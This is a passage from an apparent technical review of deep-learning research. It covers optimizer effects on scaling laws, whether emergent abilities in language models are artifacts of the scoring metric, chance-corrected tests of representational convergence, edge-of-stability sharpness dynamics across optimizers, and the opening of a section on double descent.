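Evidence on whether the optimizer changes scaling exponents is mixed. In *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, Ramani and Jain (2026) compared five optimizers on random-feature regression, a simple model that theorists often use to study scaling. Optimizers that rescale the gradient differently in different directions gave consistently larger exponents for model size. Whether this holds for large language models is an open question. *Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling* (2026) reports that seven optimizers behaved differently during training, but the loss fell as D^(−1/3) for all of them once the learning rate was tuned for each amount of data D. Both results can be true, since the first concerns model size and the second concerns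 data.

Simon and colleagues found no theory that reliably predicts exponents in realistic settings, but they count Cagnetta and colleagues' work as progress. They also note that the observed exponents don't look like simple fractions, which is hard to reconcile with a universal 1/3. An experiment could distinguish the two theories by training one architecture on several texts with different values of γ/(2c), all with sharply peaked next-token probabilities. If Liu and colleagues are right, the exponent in τ should stay near 1/3 for every text in single-pass training. Cagnetta and colleagues' theory implies that the data exponent should change from text to text when data are the limiting resource. Both predictions could hold if the two theories describe different regimes of training.

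## How to tell whether the measure creates the pattern

The scaling laws above describe loss, which falls smoothly as networks grow, but scores on particular tasks often do not change smoothly. In one family of language models, the smaller models all fail at three-digit addition and the next size up can do it. Such a jump could come from the network or from the way researchers score its answers. The same doubt applies to the claim that separately trained networks come to represent the world in similar ways, because the formula researchers choose determines what counts as similar.

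### Abilities that seem to arrive suddenly

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a graph of score against training compute, the score stays near chance up to some threshold and then rises well above it. They collected eight examples from five families of language models, including these:

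| Task | First model clearly above chance | Weights | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| MMLU, multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| TruthfulQA, questions that invite false answers | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| Word in Context, a test of word meaning | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |

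The model size at which an ability appears can vary. Chinchilla scored above chance on parts of MMLU with a quarter of Gopher's weights, and Wei and colleagues expected better training data to lower the thresholds too. Their main claim was that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extending the curve from smaller models. If that is right, a developer can't tell from small models what a large one will be able to do.

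### Smooth progress under all-or-nothing marking

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed that the jumps come from the marking. Suppose a model gets each token right with probability p and the answer has L tokens. If errors are independent, the whole answer is right with probability p^L. For a ten-token answer this gives:

| Probability that a token is right | Loss per token | Wrong tokens, on average | Probability that the whole answer is right |
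|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 5.0 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 2.0 | 0.11 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

The loss falls by a factor of three to five from each row to the next, so if loss is a power of model size, the models are spaced roughly evenly on the usual logarithmic axis. The number of wrong tokens falls at every step, but about half of the rise in exact-match accuracy comes in the step from 0.80 to 0.95 per-token accuracy. A small test makes the jump look even sharper, because with 100 questions the first model would score exactly zero about nine times in ten.

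Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors are not independent. If a model's mistakes cluster in a few answers, more of its answers are completely right than the formula predicts. With a per-token accuracy of 0.80, the share of perfect answers could be as high as 80%. The formula shows how a jump can arise, but the actual curve has to be measured from the model's outputs.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether the measure creates the pattern, using GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Exact-match accuracy seemed to jump with model size when answers had four or five digits. Scoring the same outputs by the number of wrong tokens showed smooth improvement instead. With more test questions, every model scored above chance even on exact match. The public versions of GPT-3 came in only four sizes, and the largest was 26 times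 the size of the next, so a fairly gradual change could look sudden.

The group then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks. More than 92% of the abilities that others had labelled emergent appeared under two measures, exact match and multiple-choice marking. This share is meaningful because BIG-Bench often applies several measures to the same task, rather than marking nearly all its tasks in those two ways.

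Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They found that on six of their tasks, loss improved at model sizes where scores were still near chance. They argued that the lack of partial credit couldn't be the whole explanation, because jumps also appear in tasks where the model picks from a list of options. But multiple-choice marking is also all-or-nothing, since a model gets no credit for raising the probability of the right option until that option overtakes the others.

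The steep rise in exact-match accuracy is real, and it matters to anyone who needs a correct sum. Schaeffer and colleagues' results undermine the inference that the network itself changed suddenly. Their results also suggest that one could forecast the rise by extending the per-token curve and calculating from it how many whole answers will be right.

### Thresholds that remain

Changing the measure doesn't remove every threshold. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reports on more than 30 models trained on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and plots their scores on 12 tasks against training loss instead of size. Models of different sizes with the same loss had about the same scores. Scores on eight tasks improved from the start. Scores on the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and a set of school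 mathematics problems in each language) stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2.

For the two exams, the group repeated the analysis with continuous measures. The probability of the correct option had the same threshold. The Brier score needs more care. It adds up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the truth, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the rest, so lower is better. A model that gives each of four options a probability of 1/4 scores

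(3/4)² + 3 × (1/4)² = 0.75

A model that puts all its probability on a randomly chosen option scores 0 a quarter of the time and 2 otherwise, or 1.5 on average. The Brier score can therefore fall smoothly from 1.5 to the chance level of 0.75 as a model becomes less overconfident, while its choices are still random. Du and colleagues saw early improvement like this, but the score was no better than 0.75 until the loss reached the threshold. Schaeffer and colleagues had used smooth Brier curves to argue that jumps in another model family, LaMDA, were artifacts of the measure. Those curves support the argument only where the scores are better than chance.

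Du and colleagues found that scores climb gradually after the threshold, so the curve has a bend more than a jump. The threshold loss of 2.2 applies only to their text and tokenizer, because losses on different texts are not comparable. The shared threshold across four such different tasks is unexplained.

### One size, two outcomes

Most scaling curves use one training run per size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers with hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes, the runs formed two groups, one that could do the longer sums and one that couldn't. On a similar counting task, the scaling curve was smooth for one seed and had a sudden jump for another.

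The average over seeds behaved differently from any single run. Suppose successful runs score 90%, failed runs 5%, and the chance of success rises from 30% to 50% to 70% over three sizes. The average rises evenly, from about 31% to 48% to 65%, while every run scores either 5% or 90%. In the real experiment, the share of runs with more than 20% accuracy also rose gradually, except for an abrupt change between two and three layers. Zhao and colleagues think that change marks the smallest depth at which the task can be learned, and most runs began to succeed only at larger sizes.

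The two groups remained when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the largest loss on any token of the answer. Exact-match scoring therefore did not create them.

To test a real language model, the researchers gave Qwen2.5-0.5B new random weights in its last attention layer and output layer, then trained it further on news text mixed with MMLU questions, 80 times for each mixture. With 5% MMLU questions, most runs scored near zero. With 10%, one group stayed near zero and another scored 25% or more. Above 20%, all 80 runs scored about 25% or more. A model three times as large had no group near zero at the 10% mixture. The two groups also appeared in the loss, and a single group was very unlikely to produce that pattern (p < 0.001).

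Guessing among four options gives 25%, so the failing runs must have done worse than guessing. They hadn't learned to answer in the required format, and much of the gap between the groups reflects format more than knowledge. The evidence for large models is also indirect, because none of these runs repeated the full pretraining.

### How often task scores follow a simple curve

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues. Scores on only 18 of them (39%) followed a simple curve when plotted against the model's loss on held-out text. On the other 28, scores got worse as models improved, changed direction, jumped, varied too much or showed no trend.

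The same task can also behave differently in two studies. Lourie and colleagues show three examples among the ten tasks that both Gadre and colleagues and another group used. CommonsenseQA scores changed direction in Gadre and colleagues' study, which offered fewer answer choices, but followed a clean curve in the other group's study. BoolQ scores showed no trend in the other group's study because its models covered too narrow a range of loss.

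Even the choice of held-out text matters. On the question-answering task CoQA, models trained on the RedPajama text collection looked better than models trained on the web collection C4 when the researchers measured loss on C4, but worse when they measured it on programming code. The 39% comes from one set of models, so it is a poor estimate for tasks in general, but it is good evidence that irregular curves are common.

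A more recent review, *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), concludes that well-chosen measures remove some but not all of this irregularity. It also cites Mayilvahanan and colleagues' finding that loss corresponds to ability as long as the pretraining data stay the same, even if the architecture and tokenizer change. This is compatible with Lourie and colleagues' result, because loss can completely determine a score even when the curve between them bends, as it did for MMLU in Du and colleagues' models. No one can safely extrapolate such a curve from its flat part.

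Large collections of public models show fewer jumps. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a reanalysis of two sets of leaderboard results, with 1,186 and 4,569 models, in which none of the twelve benchmarks showed a sharp transition. But a leaderboard mixes models with different data and training recipes. If each family jumps at a different size, the combined curve will look gradual, so the missing jumps are only weak evidence about any one family.

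### Comparing two networks' representations

A network represents an input as a vector, the list of numbers that one of its layers produces. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) claims that different networks' representations become more alike as the networks improve, even when one network learns from pictures and another from text. Simon and colleagues include this among the universal behaviours that support their case for a theory.

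Nobody can compare the vectors directly, because two networks have different numbers of units and no shared order for them. Researchers instead compare which inputs each network places close together. For pictures and text, this takes a set of n pictures with captions. The vision network processes the pictures and the language model processes the captions. For each picture i, N_X(i) is the set of the k other pictures closest to it in the vision network, and N_Y(i) is the set of the k captions closest to its caption in the language model. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two sets have in common:

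mutual k-NN = (1/n) Σ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

A score of 1 means that every input has the same neighbours in both networks. Huh and colleagues compared networks on pictures and captions from Wikipedia and found that language models with lower loss agreed more with vision networks. Among 78 vision networks, those that did well on more tasks also agreed more with one another.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" explains the trend it measures by proposing that all networks approach one statistical model of reality, which it compares to Plato's ideal forms. The trend doesn't depend on that proposal and could also come from similar training data.

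### Similarity between unrelated networks

A second popular measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), makes a table for each network of how similar its responses are to every pair of inputs, then compares the tables. It can give unrelated networks a high score because random vectors with many dimensions are almost perpendicular to one another. If a layer has many more units than there are inputs, its table therefore has large values where an input is compared with itself and small values elsewhere. Two such tables are similar regardless of what the networks have learned.

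For random vectors that vary equally in every direction, the expected score is roughly d/(d + n), where d is the width and n is the number of inputs. With 1,024 inputs, two unrelated networks of width 192 would score about 0.16, and two of width 8,192 would score about 0.89. Real representations vary more in some directions than in others, so their scores will be inflated by different amounts. Larger models tend to be wider, so with a fixed set of inputs, this effect alone could make larger models appear more similar. Using more inputs reduces the effect. The chance level of mutual k-NN does not depend on width. It is k/(n − 1), or about 1% for ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs.

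*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies a second source of inflation. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers to compare, while a 24-layer and an 80-layer network have 1,920. The highest chance score tends to rise with the number of pairs, so deeper networks look more alike.

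The correction estimates the chance level from the data:

1. Compute the reported score, including the search for the best pair of layers.
2. Shuffle the captions so that they no longer match the pictures, using the same shuffle for every layer.
3. Repeat the whole computation, search included, for many shuffles.
4. Take the value τ that only 5% of the scores exceed.
5. Report (score − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if the score is below τ.

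A raw score of 0.60 becomes 0.20 if τ is 0.50 and 0.56 if τ is 0.10. Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models with Huh and colleagues' 1,024 captioned pictures. They then checked how strongly each measure still tracked the language models' ability:

| Measure | What it compares | Correlation with ability, raw | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | All pairwise similarities | 0.86 | 0.45 |
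| Procrustes | Positions after the best rotation | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual k-NN | Which inputs are neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |
| CKNNA | Similarities among shared neighbours | about 0.87 | about 0.87 |

The better language models match vision networks more closely in which inputs are neighbours, but apparently not in the distances between inputs, since a version of CKA that emphasizes nearby points showed no similarity after correction. The researchers found the same difference between CKA and mutual k-NN results for video, where the trend appeared only with the larger video networks. They conclude that networks converge on shared neighbourhoods, with little evidence of further convergence. That is a fair reading, although a correlation of 0.45 is too large to rule out some convergence in overall structure.

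### Other tests of convergence

The surviving measure also depends on the number of inputs, for a different reason. When *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) increased the set from 1,024 captioned pictures to about a million, while still comparing small, fixed numbers of neighbours, the trend with language ability became much weaker. Chance inflation can't explain this, since chance agreement was already low. The larger set is probably a stricter test. Ten neighbours are the closest 1% of a thousand pictures, where sharing a broad subject may be enough, but the closest 0.001% of a million, where models must agree on fine detail to pick the same ones. The convergence that Gröger and colleagues confirmed may therefore be fairly coarse.

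The captions also matter. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that the trend continues in newer language models if the captions are clean and informative. But vision and language models still agree far less than two models of the same kind do, so similarity can correlate strongly with ability and still be modest. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) accounts for the many captions that suit one picture and the many pictures that suit one caption, and reports that the shared structure reflects fine distinctions that people also make. This is slightly at odds with the million-picture result, though the two studies measured different things.

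Experiments that change a network depend less on any similarity formula. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) identifies, for each word, the direction in a layer that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word. The directions in language models approximately matched those in vision models after a rotation. The experimenters then took a word's direction from a text-only model, rotated it, and added it to part of the image representation in a model that handles both pictures and text. This changed the model's answer about which object was in the picture, but only for the region where they had added the direction.

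This is stronger evidence of a usable shared structure than a correlation would be, but the altered model had learned from text as well as pictures. The result conflicts only to a limited extent with Gröger and colleagues' finding that distances don't agree. Although a rotation preserves distances, this study compares directions for words, while theirs compares positions of inputs.

### Checks to run

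Researchers can check whether the measure creates the pattern by reporting several measures that could give different answers. The RV coefficient, another similarity score, equals linear CKA when the data are centred, so agreement between the two adds no evidence. Exact match and multiple-choice accuracy differ more, but neither measures partial progress. For neighbour scores, researchers can vary both the number of neighbours and the number of inputs.

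The chance baseline should go through every step of the analysis that the real scores go through. When Gröger and colleagues corrected the score for each pair of layers separately and then picked the highest, unrelated networks still looked more alike as they got deeper. The effect disappeared when they corrected the final maximum instead. For task scores, the baseline should include both a model that guesses confidently and one that spreads its probability evenly.

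Saving the raw continuous outputs, including the probability of every option and the loss on every token of the correct answer, lets researchers re-score the answers later with a different measure. Schaeffer and colleagues could re-score GPT-3's answers because they could query the models. For most other families they had only published scores, which nobody can convert back into probabilities.

A final check is to run the whole procedure on synthetic cases with a known answer. Gröger and colleagues used random data with no relation between the two networks, and their corrected method reported a relation at most 5% of the time. When they added a shared signal, the method detected it more often as the signal grew stronger. Schaeffer and colleagues made image networks appear to gain sudden abilities by choosing a sharp measure.

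Testing whether a continuous measure hides real jumps requires a task with a true threshold. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) provides one, a retrieval problem that a transformer can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers. Researchers can use this problem to check that their measure can reveal a threshold, though the paper doesn't show that MMLU or arithmetic has one.

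## How far the curvature plateau extends across optimizers and networks

Full-batch gradient descent usually brings sharpness to a plateau near 2/η, where η is the learning rate. Experimenters can test how far this pattern extends by changing one condition at a time and checking whether the plateau stays, moves or disappears. The plateau is well suited to such tests because simple algebra predicts where it should move.

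### Why the limit is 2/η

Suppose the loss depends on a single weight x and has constant curvature λ, so that L(x) = ½λx². The gradient is λx, and one step of gradient descent turns x into

x − ηλx = (1 − ηλ)x

The loss is lowest at x = 0, so x is also the error, and each step multiplies it by 1 − ηλ. The error shrinks only if this factor is between −1 and 1, which requires λ to be below 2/η. With η = 0.01, the limit is 200:

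| Curvature | Factor per step | Size of the error after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | −0.5 | practically zero |
| 190 | −0.9 | 0.5% of the original |
| 200 | −1 | unchanged |
| 210 | −1.1 | 117 times the original |

At a curvature of 210, every step jumps over the minimum and lands 10% further away on the other side.

With many weights and constant curvature, the same rule applies separately along each eigenvector of the Hessian. The largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness, therefore crosses the limit first. Conventional advice was to keep the learning rate low enough to prevent this.

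### The plateau in full-batch training

The curvature of a real network's loss changes as the weights move. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, measured what happens when it reaches the limit. Their main example was a network with two hidden layers of 200 units, trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. With η = 0.01, its sharpness climbed to the limit of 200. The weights then began to swing back and forth along the steepest direction, and the swings grew, as the algebra implies. After about 215 steps, the swings were large enough to make the loss jump.

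If the curvature had been constant, the swings would have kept growing. In the network, sharpness hovered at or just above 200, and the loss fluctuated from step to step but fell over long stretches. The group called the initial rise in sharpness progressive sharpening and the phase after it the edge of stability.

The clearest evidence that the learning rate sets the level comes from changing the rate partway through a run. The group trained at η = 2/200 until sharpness levelled off near 200, then cut η to 2/300 at step 6,000. Sharpness immediately began climbing again and levelled off near 300. If the network settled near 200 whatever the learning rate, sharpness would have stayed there after the cut.

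The pattern recurred in all eleven networks the group trained on these photographs, with two losses and a range of learning rates. Some networks were fully connected and others convolutional, and they used several activation functions (the simple nonlinear operation each unit applies). The pattern also appeared in a transformer trained on the WikiText-2 language task, in small networks fitted to artificial data, and in three standard image networks trained on all of CIFAR-10.

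A low enough learning rate avoids the plateau but makes training very slow. When the group trained a VGG network with almost infinitely small steps, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Staying below the limit throughout would require a learning rate η below 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. With η = 0.16, which puts the limit at 12.5, training took 329 steps. Anyone who trains this network at a reasonable speed will therefore reach the plateau.

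Other groups had already seen parts of this. According to Cohen and colleagues, Wu and colleagues found in 2018 that gradient descent finished with a sharpness of about 2/η, and Kopitkov and Indelman saw a closely related quantity level off near that value in 2020. These earlier results are valuable because much of the later full-batch evidence comes from papers Jeremy Cohen co-wrote.

### Exceptions in full-batch training

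Sharpness usually stays on the plateau with mean squared error, but with cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, it often drops near the end of training. For two classes, the curvature contains a factor p(1 − p), where p is the probability the network gives to the right class. This factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when p is 0.99, so sharpness falls as the network becomes confident. A related quantity that leaves out this factor keeps rising.

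Cohen and colleagues list several other exceptions:

- If a network is shallow or very wide, or the data are easy, sharpness may rise so little that it never reaches the limit at a sensible learning rate.
- Batch normalization rescales each unit's values using their average and spread over the batch. Combined with mean squared error, it sometimes made sharpness start high, drop steeply and never recover.
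- With batch normalization and very low learning rates, sharpness sometimes levelled off below 2/η at the weights themselves, but just above 2/η at points between one step and the next.
- Networks with ReLU activations, which have a sharp corner at zero, sometimes levelled off slightly early. A smooth approximation of the loss may be a poor guide near such corners.

The third exception comes from where the experimenter measures. The others are real limits on the claim, but it still holds for most ordinary image networks.

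### Momentum and Adam

Momentum carries a fraction β of each step over into the next. It changes the algebra, and so it moves the limit:

| Full-batch optimizer | What levels off | Level | With η = 0.01 and β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Sharpness | 2/η | 200 |
| Polyak momentum | Sharpness | (2 + 2β)/η | 380 |
| Nesterov momentum | Sharpness | (2 + 2β)/((1 + 2β)η) | 136 |
| Adam | Preconditioned sharpness | (2 + 2β)/((1 − β)η) | 3,800 |

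The two momentum formulas come from the 2021 paper, which found that, for several values of β, sharpness rose to the predicted level and stayed there. The predictions used no fitted constants.

Adam needs a different measure because it gives each weight its own step size. It keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradients and divides that weight's step by the square root of the average. The measure, called preconditioned sharpness, is the largest eigenvalue of P⁻¹H, where H is the Hessian and P is a diagonal matrix of these divisors. The exact algebra no longer works because P changes during training, so *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) derives the limit for a "frozen" Adam whose divisors stay fixed. With the common setting β = 0.9, this limit is 38/η.

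Under real Adam, preconditioned sharpness also levelled off at the predicted value. This held each time the group varied the learning rate, β or the speed at which the divisors adapt, and it held in three more image networks. With eight related optimizers, including AdamW and RMSProp, preconditioned sharpness settled at or just above each optimizer's own limit. The one exception was at extremely low learning rates, where full-batch Adam sometimes levelled off below the limit.

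Ordinary sharpness keeps rising under Adam. When the weights start to swing, their gradients get larger, and so do the divisors in P. This shortens the steps and brings preconditioned sharpness back under the limit without making the loss any flatter. At higher learning rates the curvature itself also drops. So the claim that sharpness levels off is false for Adam, and the claim that preconditioned sharpness levels off is true. At the same training speed, Adam also ended up in much sharper regions than gradient descent with momentum. (Whether low sharpness improves generalization is a separate question.)

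### Small batches

The original claim fails with small random batches. In the 2021 experiments, sharpness did not always settle under stochastic gradient descent (SGD), and nobody could predict its level from the settings. Sharpness tended to be lower with smaller batches. In the 2022 experiments with Adam on ResNet-50 and ImageNet, preconditioned sharpness also depended on batch size, rising almost to the full-batch limit with the largest of three batch sizes and staying lower with the other two.

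A one-weight example shows how noise can lower the limit. Suppose the curvature differs from batch to batch, with average λ and variance v. On average, each step multiplies the squared error by

(1 − ηλ)² + η²v

apart from a constant amount of noise. With η = 0.01 and λ = 150, the first term is 0.25. If the curvature has a standard deviation of 80 between batches, the second term is 0.64, the total is 0.89, and training is stable. With a standard deviation of 100, the total is 1.25 and the error grows, although the average curvature is well below 200. Sharpness alone therefore can't determine the limit.

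In 2024, Andreyev and Beneventano proposed a different measure, Batch Sharpness, which is roughly the curvature of each batch's own loss in the direction of that batch's gradient, averaged over batches. According to *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026), Batch Sharpness levels off at 2/η for plain SGD. With momentum, it levels off at 2(1 − β)/η for small batches and approaches the full-batch momentum limit for large ones. With β = 0.9, these levels are 0.2/η and 3.8/η. Compared with plain SGD, momentum therefore allows higher sharpness with large batches but keeps it lower with small ones, where the full-batch formula would be badly wrong.

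The new quantity settles at simple multiples of 1/η across learning rates, which would be unlikely if researchers had chosen it only because it happened to flatten in one setting. But they looked for it after the old quantity failed, which is some reason for doubt.

### Learning-rate schedules

Engineers usually change the learning rate during training, which moves the limit too. The 2022 study trained transformers to translate English into German, raising the learning rate steadily to 0.001 over 40,000 steps. The limit of 38/η therefore fell throughout this warmup, reaching 38,000 at the end. With batches of 10,240, preconditioned sharpness rose until it met the falling limit and then followed it down. With batches of 1,024, it behaved similarly but slightly below the limit. Together with the cut in learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300, this shows that the plateau moves whether the learning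 rate is raised or lowered.

Lowering the learning rate late in training, as most language-model recipes do, can take training off the edge of stability. The limit on sharpness jumps when the rate drops, and training may end before sharpness reaches it again.

### Tests on language models

Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, ran the broadest test of this kind on language models. They examined over 3,000 checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from more than 100 training runs, with models of 43 million to 787 million weights. Since no single eigenvalue sets the limit when batches are small, they tested for instability directly:

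1. At a checkpoint, replace the loss on each batch with a quadratic approximation, whose curvature is constant.
2. Estimate the most negative curvature and add just enough positive curvature to cancel it.
3. Simulate training on this approximation at several learning rates near the real one, using the same sequence of batches each time.
4. Find the lowest learning rate at which the weights run away, and divide it by the real one.

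A run is at the edge of stability when the ratio is near 1. This definition reduces to the original one for full-batch gradient descent, but Cai and colleagues argue that Batch Sharpness does not.

The second step matters because the loss always curved downwards in some directions. In such a direction, the factor 1 − ηλ is greater than 1 at every learning rate, so the approximation diverges even though real training is stable. After warmup, the negative curvature was at most about a tenth of the largest positive curvature in magnitude.

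Many checkpoints had a ratio near 1, across all the model sizes. But the pattern depended on the batch size and the learning rate. The smallest models spent more of their training at the edge with batches of 512 or 1,024 than with batches of 256. After the early phase, the simulation stayed stable at every learning rate tested if the batch size was below a certain value. Runs left the edge after a cut in the learning rate. They sometimes returned after a moderate cut, but never after a large one.

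At very high learning rates, training can go past the edge of stability. With a peak learning rate of 0.04, the simulation became unstable at about a tenth of the rate in use, and the final loss was worse. So a run that looks stable isn't necessarily near a ratio of 1.

The batch size at which the edge appeared was highest for FineWeb, a large web collection, and lowest for OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical pages. It tended to be higher for datasets where large batches did little harm to the final loss. This relation is only suggestive, since it comes from five datasets and both estimates come from the same runs.

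Larger models have been tested in less detail. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) introduces a substitute for sharpness that takes less compute to calculate, and reports both progressive sharpening and the edge of stability in OLMo-2 models with up to 7 billion weights. That extends the pattern to models about nine times larger than Cai and colleagues' largest, but with a different measure, so the two studies do not yet form a single series of measurements across model sizes.

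The plateau is more complicated under Muon, a newer optimizer that adjusts the update to each weight matrix as a whole. *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that in a model with 130 million weights, a version of sharpness adapted to Muon approached 2/η at all four learning rates tested while the rate was constant. A second quantity, effective curvature, was much lower and stayed near its own boundary, where a step neither raises nor lowers the loss on balance.

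With momentum of 0.95, consecutive Muon updates pointed in fairly similar directions throughout training (median cosine 0.712, where 1 means identical directions), yet effective curvature stayed near its boundary. A curvature limit may therefore hold without the obvious back-and-forth swings of gradient descent. However, averaging over many steps through momentum makes consecutive updates similar and could hide such swings.

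### How swings reduce sharpness

Why don't the swings grow until training fails? Damian and colleagues proposed an answer in 2022, called self-stabilization. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, explain it by keeping one more term than the quadratic approximation does. Suppose the weights are a distance x from their average position w̄, along the steepest direction u. If S is the sharpness, the gradient there is approximately

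∇L(w̄) + xSu + ½x²∇S

The first term is the ordinary gradient, which lowers the loss. The second pushes the weights back towards the average position, and overshoots if S is above 2/η. The third points in the direction that increases sharpness fastest. Gradient descent subtracts it, so every swing moves the weights towards flatter regions. This term is proportional to x², so it has the same effect on both sides of the swing, and a swing ten times larger reduces sharpness a hundred times faster.

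This produces a repeating cycle:

1. Progressive sharpening raises S above 2/η.
2. The swings grow, slowly at first.
3. Once they are large, the third term quickly brings S below 2/η.
4. The swings shrink, the third term fades, and S starts to rise again.

A quadratic approximation cannot reproduce this cycle because its curvature never changes. When several eigenvalues reach the limit together, the weights oscillate in several directions at once, often chaotically, but the same feedback keeps all of those eigenvalues near 2/η.

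An earlier experiment supports the causal claim. In 2019, Jastrzębski and colleagues ran a version of SGD that removed all movement along the steepest direction, and sharpness rose more than usual. The mechanism also doesn't seem to need a neural network. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (2022), Zhu, Wang and colleagues built a simple function with the same behaviour and proved that gradient descent finishes with sharpness close to 2/η for a large region of starting points.

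### Predicting the average path

The exact swings are hard to predict, so the central-flow paper predicts the path they average out to. Over many swings, x averages to zero and the second term disappears. The third remains, because x² is never negative. If σ² is the average of x², the weights follow

dw/dt = −η [∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)]

This leaves σ² to be determined. The authors choose the only value that keeps sharpness exactly at the limit:

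σ² = 2⟨∇S, −∇L⟩ / ‖∇S‖²

The numerator measures how fast sharpness would rise if the weights simply followed the gradient downhill. The faster it would rise, the larger the swings needed to hold it back. When sharpness is below the limit, σ² is zero and the equation becomes gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The general version allows the weights to swing along any number of directions.

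The equation assumes that sharpness stays at 2/η, so the evidence for it comes from its other predictions. Cohen and colleagues ran the equation and the real optimizer from the same starting weights on six architectures, including convolutional networks, transformers and the sequence model Mamba, with two losses each. The two paths generally stayed close, while gradient flow drifted far away. The equation also predicted how widely the weights swung. In one stretch of training where the weights swung along three directions, it tracked the size of the swings in each, although the individual swings looked erratic.

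It also explains why the loss can rise from step to step while training makes progress. With one swinging direction, the swings add about σ²/η to the average loss, which is 0.01 when σ and η are both 0.01. The loss never rises along the averaged path.

The agreement gets worse at high learning rates, after very large spikes, and in networks with abrupt activations such as ReLU. It is also worse for cross-entropy than for mean squared error. The derivation is informal, the networks were small, and the method covers full-batch gradient descent and RMSProp but not momentum or small batches. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) addresses Adam with momentum but not small batches, which is a large gap because nearly all practical training uses them. The explanation therefore works well for smooth networks in full-batch training, but the plateau has been measured well beyond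 that setting.

### Why sharpness rises in the first place

Self-stabilization explains why sharpness stops rising but assumes that something keeps pushing it up. In the central-flow equation, that push is the quantity ⟨∇S, −∇L⟩, which the researchers measure from the network at each moment. The theory doesn't predict its sign or size. The 2021 paper said its authors did not know why progressive sharpening occurs, and the central-flow paper still called it theoretically unexplained.

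In experiments, the rise in curvature is smaller in wider networks, in shallow networks, and on easy tasks. For infinitely wide networks with one particular scaling of the weights, theory predicts no rise, because the Hessian barely changes during training. The theory fits the experiments but doesn't predict how large the rise will be in an ordinary network.

*A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) proposes two conditions for reaching the plateau: the level at which sharpness stabilizes must be above its starting value, and the effective learning rate must allow sharpness to increase. The first is nearly a restatement, since sharpness can't rise to a level below its starting value. Such conditions can help an engineer tell whether a run will reach the plateau, but they don't explain what makes sharpness rise. A quantitative explanation would have to predict from the architecture and data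 that VGG's sharpness can grow about 350-fold while a shallow network's hardly changes.

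## Which conditions double descent and neural collapse need

Double descent and neural collapse both appear when a network fits its training data exactly or almost exactly, a state called interpolation. In double descent, test error falls, rises to a peak and falls again as the network grows. In neural collapse, a classifier's last hidden layer comes to represent all the training examples of a class with almost the same vector. Researchers have found both effects in many networks, but ordinary changes to the data or the training recipe can remove either one. Claims about them are therefore of little use unless they state the conditions.

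### Peaks in size, training time and data

In statistics textbooks, test error follows a U-shaped curve as models grow, because a model with too few adjustable numbers misses the pattern and one with too many fits the noise. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, extended the curve to larger models. Their simplest networks had a first layer of fixed random features, so only the output layer learned. When these networks were trained on 10,000 MNIST digits, test error peaked at 10,000 features, just enough to fit every digit, and the predictions there were useless. With more features, the error dropped below the lowest point of the U.

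They then trained all the weights of networks with one hidden layer on 4,000 digits. The peak came near 40,000 weights (the number of examples times the ten outputs), which is only about 50 hidden units. It was narrow, so a researcher who tried a few widely spaced sizes could easily miss it.

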